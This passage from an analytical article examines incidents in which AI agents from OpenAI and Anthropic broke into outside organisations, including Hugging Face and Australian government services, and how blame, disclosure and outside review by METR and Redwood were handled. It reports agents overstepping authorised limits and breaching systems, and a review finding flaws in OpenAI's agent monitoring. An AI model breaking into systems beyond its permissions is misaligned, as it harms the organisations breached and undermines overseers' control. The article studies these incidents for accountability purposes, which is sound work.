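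Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Holding back a product is a stronger signal than holding back an experiment, because the company gives up sales and its competitors may gain them. But customers cannot tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready to sell.

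### When two organisations share the blame

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made its own disclosure on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April, according to the Anadolu Agency. At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's Dave Orr said the company had searched hundreds of millions of records after the Hugging Face break-in for break-ins like those at Australian government services, and had found none. The search is a reasonable part of a diagnosis, but nobody on the committee could repeat it.

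When an outside body runs a test that is wrongly configured, it can be unclear who is responsible. AI developers sometimes have such bodies test their models, including the contractor Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute. Dubach notes that OpenAI said incidents involving these two were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. If a contractor runs a test, the developer supplies a model that is able to break in somewhere, and the contractor may control the environment that fails to stop it, so each can truthfully point to the other's part in the failure.

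Gillespie and Dietz's model does not fit an incident involving two organisations well, because it assumes that the cause lies inside one. They expect an apology that blames outsiders to do little for trust, but in this case such an apology might be accurate. The two organisations could instead publish a single account of who chose the settings, who was watching the agent and who was responsible for warning the victim. If each waits for the other to finish investigating, the victim may hear nothing from either.

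A hospital may face the same division of responsibility even without a contractor. If the reporting agent gets into another clinic's records, its supplier can blame the language model, and the model's developer can blame the permissions the supplier gave the agent. A contract can name the company that must notify the hospital, whoever is at fault.

### What outsiders could check

Hugging Face established through its own investigation that somebody had attacked it, so that fact did not depend on OpenAI's honesty, but much of the rest did. METR and Redwood worked from messages and about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or the earlier incidents in training.

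OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said that, apart from what the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used computing credits worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI twice invited the researchers back to fill gaps in their data. The researchers admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from calling in investigators had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI's other outside check came from CrowdStrike, a security firm it had hired to assist its lawyers.

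Outsiders knew less about the remedies than about the attack. In October METR and Redwood published a summary of a separate review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They had not verified the repairs that OpenAI reported, and could not disclose what the company had removed from the summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI is also the only source on whether the training pauses took place and how much they covered.

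As one remedy, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model chiefly responsible for the attack, and cut off its own researchers' access. This stops the model from doing further harm, but it may also have made checking harder, because a model that nobody can run is difficult to study. METR has since called for independent investigations that would trace misconduct to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's countermeasures address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

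The Medicare case is better documented on the government's side, because a senator could demand the papers, which show when OpenAI's email arrived. But the date by which OpenAI knew of the break-in can only have come from OpenAI. The same applies to an improvement Kwon described to the committee. He said that the week before, OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours. The state can confirm when the message arrived but has no way to confirm when the 48 hours began. Without access to the company's internal records, outsiders can't tell whether it reports quickly or is slow to admit what it knows.

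In November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident. The legislation it plans for next year will require AI companies to report such incidents immediately and will create a regulator that can impose penalties. Until then companies can choose whether to disclose incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news report.

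These measures are controls, so they can lower the risk to Australian agencies whether or not anyone trusts OpenAI again. Support for them doesn't show how far trust has fallen or recovered, because people can trust a company and still want it to report break-ins. Tracking trust would require repeated surveys of the same people, using the same questions and ideally starting before the incident.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would welcome a reporting law. Such a law would protect agencies better than a promise, but agencies would learn less about the company from prompt notice, because it might be acting only to avoid penalties. The notice to New South Wales came before any such law, but also in the week before Kwon had to face the committee.
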